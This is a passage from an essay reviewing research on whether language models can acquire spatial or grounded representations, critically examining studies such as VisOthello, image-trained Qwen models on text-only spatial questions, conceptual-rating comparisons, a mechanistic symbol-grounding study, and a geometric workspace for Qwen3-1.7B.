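Such a match is still much weaker than a positive answer to Molyneux's question. It can reflect similarities between kinds of things, such as cats and dogs, regardless of where they are. A test for a spatial format would have to match scenes that contain the same objects in different arrangements. In addition, the researchers' program does the matching, as if a third person compared notes from a blind person and a sighted one, and the text model never uses the result. The captions also came from people who had looked at pictures, which helps explain the shared structure but means that the two sources were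 connected from the start.

*If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) tests an easier version of the question, in which the model already has some visual knowledge. It reports that such a model can learn to recognise a new kind of object from a written description, much as a sighted person might recognise a zebra at the zoo after reading about zebras.

### An Othello model that sees the board

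Othello allows a more controlled comparison because every game can be represented as both a list of moves and a series of board positions. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built VisOthello, a transformer that receives the moves together with a picture of the board before each move. They used about 25,000 games played by people online, which gave them 1.56 million pictures.

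VisOthello learns by predicting hidden moves. Usually the researchers hide 15% of the moves at random, but in a fifth of cases they hide every move from some point on, along with the pictures that would reveal them. The model also has to judge whether a list of moves and a series of pictures come from the same game. ResNet, an image network already trained to predict moves from single pictures of the board, converts each picture into numbers.

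BERT, a text transformer, is the fairest comparison because it has the same basic design and learned to fill in the same gaps from moves alone. The table shows results for models that started from random weights, including a copy of Othello-GPT trained on these games.

| Model | Input | Legal moves, 1,000 games | Legal moves, 20,000 games | Exact move, 1,000 games | Exact move, 20,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
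| Othello-GPT | Moves | 20.8% | 79.7% | 1.9% | 27.6% |
| BERT | Moves | 89.5% | 92.9% | 20.5% | 39.3% |
| ResNet | One picture | 62.4% | 87.2% | 10.9% | 21.3% |
| VisOthello | Moves and pictures | 91.3% | 93.8% | 27.2% | 36.7% |

VisOthello had the highest share of legal predictions at every size of training set. With 3,000 games, 92.9% of its predictions were legal, a level BERT needed 20,000 games to match. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning from both moves and pictures is more efficient. But with 20,000 games, BERT was better at predicting the exact move the player chose. The large gap between Othello-GPT and BERT shows that the method of training on moves mattered far more than adding pictures.

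The evidence that images make learning more data-efficient is also flawed. VisOthello's image network had trained on all 20,000 games even when the rest of the model saw only 1,000, so VisOthello indirectly had access to much more data than BERT. Replacing the image network with one that had never trained on Othello, or with simple shrunken pictures, lowered the share of legal moves from 94.0% to between 91.8% and 92.4%. These lower figures are no better than BERT's without pictures, though each comes from a single run.

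Even a clean gain from adding pictures would have two possible explanations. The pictures may help because they are visual, or because they show who owns every square, which BERT would otherwise have to work out by tracking all the flips, the hardest part of the problem. An experiment could test this by giving BERT the current board as a list of 64 labels in a fixed but scrambled order. If the list helped as much as the pictures, the benefit would come from knowing the board state, whatever its format.

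The probe results have the same problem. A linear probe read the board better from VisOthello than from BERT, scoring 77.6 out of 100 compared with 62.3. But VisOthello was already ahead before training, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the image network. On that account, the images raise the score an untrained model gets, which Garg calls the floor.

### Turning the board around

Chen and colleagues then rotated each test board by 180 degrees, which changes D3 to E6 but makes no difference to the game, and tested the models without retraining them. VisOthello's predictions were still legal 91% to 93% of the time, while ResNet's rate fell to between 28% and 35%. The researchers take this as a sign that combining pictures with moves makes a model more robust.

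Training on both moves and images makes a model more robust than training on images alone. But BERT, which saw no images, stayed at 90% to 93%, so VisOthello's stability could come entirely from the moves. A half turn is also a mild test, because it leaves Othello's opening position unchanged. Every rotated game is therefore still a legal game, and some may match games in the training data.

The study also comes close to directly testing whether moves and pictures lead to matching internal representations. The researchers aligned the activations of pairs of models without paired examples, using the method that Yuan and Søgaard had applied to text-only models.

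| Models compared | Similarity before training | Similarity after 20,000 games |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and ResNet | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| Othello-GPT and ResNet | 33.9 | 47.9 |
| VisOthello and ResNet | 23.0 | 57.8 |
| BERT and Othello-GPT | 90.4 | 63.3 |

Training brought the two move-based models somewhat closer to the picture-based one. We would expect this if both kinds of model came to represent the position, but ResNet had also learned to predict the next move, so they may share little more than their predictions. VisOthello's increase is even less surprising because it gets its image features from a ResNet. In the last row, BERT and Othello-GPT were most alike before training, so a high score can't be a measure of shared knowledge of the game.

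### Spatial questions in words

Outside board games, developers usually make an image-trained model by training a finished language model further on pictures and text. Researchers can then give both versions the same written questions. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,892 questions about scenes described only in text, on topics including navigation, robot arms, puzzles and views from different positions. People scored 74.4%, and random guessing scored 27.3%.

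| Model | Text only | Image-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 34.81% | 35.54% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 42.57% | 45.45% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 37.91% | 42.10% |

The image-trained versions did better in all three pairs, though they received no images during the test. But the detailed results for the largest pair don't show the largest gains on the most spatial questions, where one would expect them if training on images had improved the models' grasp of space.

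| Type of question | Text only | Image-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial puzzles | 54.0% | 74.0% |
| Whether an object in one view should appear in another | 32.0% | 47.5% |
| Counting objects around the viewer | 17.9% | 28.9% |
| Mental rotation | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| The scene from another person's position | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Compass directions | 34.4% | 24.8% |

The image-trained and text-only models scored the same on taking another person's position, and the image-trained model did worse on compass directions. Its large gain on puzzles comes from only 50 questions. The text-only model scored below chance on counting, and Llama-3.1-8B, an unrelated text-only model, had exactly the same scores as it did on counting and scene layout. Both models may have been giving one stock answer. Counting alone accounts for about 0.9 points of the 2.9-point gap between the two 72-billion-weight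 models.

A more general problem is that an image-trained model has also read more text, much of it captions that describe where things are, and that text alone could have produced the improvement. A proper control would train the text-only model for just as long on the same captions without the pictures. Guo and colleagues also used image-trained Qwen models to help write some of the scene descriptions, and those descriptions may suit other Qwen models.

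In some cases, writing out the reasoning made a larger difference than training on images. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from 34.7% to 42.3% when it could write out its reasoning. Newer models may score much higher than these older ones, but comparing those trained with and without images would involve the same confounds.

### What text leaves out about concepts

Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models with people one feature at a time in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of a study they published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They asked models to rate thousands of words on scales that people had already used, such as how strongly a word stirs emotion or how much people experience the thing it names by smell or with their hands. The models' ratings were close to people's for emotion and for how easily a word calls up a mental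 picture, less close for the senses, and least close for movement.

Models also trained on images matched people more closely on some sensory features. Xu and colleagues suggest that partial access to the senses might be enough for human-like concepts. But the image-trained models also differed from the others in size and training text, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between Qwen models.

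The ratings measure how people experience things, not how things are arranged in space. A person born blind would presumably also give unusual ratings for sight, despite understanding space well and having learned a good deal about colour from conversation. A poor match between a model's sensory ratings and people's is therefore little evidence against the model having a spatial format.

Results also depend on how models are tested. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list the properties of abstract concepts rather than rate them, and their answers consistently drew on different kinds of experience than people's answers did. But it also found features related to bodily and social experience inside two Gemma 3 models. A model may represent such properties without mentioning them the way people do.

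### A measurable definition of grounding

The studies described so far used images to improve a model or compare it with another. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Wu, Ma and colleagues instead asked how a network connects a word with evidence of the thing it names.

They began with transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening at the time. Each word received two unrelated index numbers, one for when it appears in a note and one for when somebody says it. For the network, "book" in a note was as different from "book" in speech as from "horse". In a test, the note might mention a child asking for a new book, after which the child says "I love this". The researchers measured how much the note helped the network to predict the spoken word "book":

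surprisal = −log P(word | context)

gain = average (surprisal after a note about another object − surprisal after a note about the right one)

If the network gives "book" a probability of 10% after a note about a book and 2% after a note about a toy, the gain is log 5, or about 1.6. Wu and colleagues call a positive gain "grounding". They averaged the gain over 100 nouns, with ten sentences for each noun and the other 99 nouns as wrong objects.

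The gain grew during training in transformers and in Mamba-2, a newer kind of network, but hardly at all in LSTMs, an older design that compresses everything it has read into a fixed-size summary. Early in training, the gain tended to be largest for words that often appeared in both notes and speech. That link later weakened while the gain kept growing, so how often words appeared in both can't fully explain the gain.

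The researchers then found attention heads in a 12-layer transformer, mostly in layers 7 and 8, that carry information from the word in the note to the position where the network predicts the spoken word.

| What the researchers switched off | Average surprisal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.77 |
| The heads that carry the information, about seven on average | 5.62 |
| The same number of randomly chosen heads | 4.76 |

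The increase means that the typical probability of the right word fell by about half. Switching off earlier-layer heads that collect information at the word in the note made no such difference.

A second experiment used photographs. An image network that had never trained on text converted each photograph into numbers for its different regions, and the transformer learned to continue a conversation about the photograph. For comparison, the researchers used an image generator to paint over the object that the word named. Having the right object in the photograph still made the word easier to predict, though the effect was smaller than in the first experiment. Switching off the attention heads that attended to the object's region raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.40, while switching off random heads raised it to 7.87.

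Wu and colleagues say they follow Harnad in treating grounding as a causal link between a symbol and its referent, and that earlier work relied on correlations. The causal link they found in their first experiment, however, runs from one token to another. A network trained on French and English text would pass the same test if "cheval" earlier in a passage made "horse" more likely, but nobody would say the French word grounds the English one. The notes could equally describe an invented planet. Wu and colleagues accept that this part can be seen as a study of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to one another.

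The photographs bring the experiment closer to Harnad's proposal, which ties words to sensory representations. Light from a real horse affected the camera, and the resulting numbers affected the word. The experiment shows that the network uses this chain, and we can't say the same of a model trained only on text. It doesn't explain what makes the numbers represent the horse instead of, say, the pattern of light, so someone who accepts teleosemantics would still want to know what training selected the numbers for. It also concerns only the names of objects, not how the network represents their locations.

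### Answers that have to come from the geometry

Pictures may be the wrong thing to add to a model if people born blind can represent space without them. Magnan and Kozlowski (2026) make this argument in *The Missing Root*, citing blindness and aphantasia, a condition in which people can't form mental pictures but can still do mental rotation with normal accuracy. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, a geometric workspace without images.

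The workspace stores 37 numbers for each object in a two-dimensional scene. Five give its position, rotation and size, and the other 32 encode the shape of its outline. The model fills in the numbers for each object from a description such as "a blue cup and a red coin", and changes them when instructed to move or turn something. The numbers enter the model alongside the words, through extra layers that add 4.4% to its weights.

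Such a model could easily ignore its workspace. Suppose a triangle is at −0.6, a cup is at 0.2, and the text says to move the triangle 0.8 to the right. The model can answer that the triangle is now in the cup by adding −0.6 and 0.8 to get 0.2, without using the geometry. To prevent this, the model loses access to the earlier text and earlier versions of the scene once it produces a special marker, which it does before answering. It can then use only the current workspace and the question.

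The researchers could then change what was in the workspace and see what happened to the answers. They used 300 new problems.

| Contents of the workspace | All | Naming a shape | Position | Contact and gaps | Longer puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own numbers | 71% | 100% | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| The correct numbers | 70% | 100% | 96% | 58% | 61% |
| Zeros | 38% | 0% | 54% | 30% | 41% |
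| Random numbers | 36% | 0% | 57% | 26% | 39% |

The first two rows are nearly equal, so the model writes the scene accurately. The last two rows show that its answers depend on the workspace. The model reads positions very well but is much worse at judging whether two outlines touch, even when it has the correct numbers.

The model also handled descriptions without coordinates. Given three or four statements about which objects were to the left of or above others, it built a scene that satisfied all of them in 99% to 100% of cases. It then correctly answered every question about relations the text had not stated, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers zeroed or randomised the workspace. An and colleagues' models could sometimes have solved this kind of problem by counting the words "left" and "right", but this model could not, because the text was hidden when it answered.

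A correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model solved a problem verbally or spatially, and a probe can show only that spatial information is present. Masking the text helps because all the information the model needs must then pass through one known place, in a known format. A researcher can read that information, replace it and predict the result.

But the mask covers only the last step. The model still has the text while it updates the workspace, so it could do the sum −0.6 + 0.8 verbally and write down the answer. A stricter experiment would also replace the workspace with a different, sensible scene and check that the model answers correctly for that scene. Replacing it with random numbers mainly shows that a damaged workspace leads to wrong answers. Magnan and Kozlowski also don't report how the original Qwen model does on the same problems, so it is unclear whether the workspace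 makes the model better at them.

The workspace is in a spatial format because its designers chose coordinates, much like Code B on the 3 by 3 board. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to use a spatial format, but not that it would develop one from text. The outlines are a partial exception, because the model had to use what it had learned from text to draw shapes for 32 nouns that were missing from its spatial training, such as "umbrella" and "croissant". It chose the right basic shape 74% of the time, but it could only blend about 50 stored shapes and failed to produce a heart or a spoon.

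The same design could help in studying Othello-GPT, whose later layers can still access the earlier moves after the network's representation of the board is nearly complete. Researchers could block that access from layer 5 on, leaving only the activations at the latest move. If the network still predicted legal moves, those activations would have to contain everything it needs to do so. If it didn't, the board that probes decode from those activations would be only part of what the network uses.
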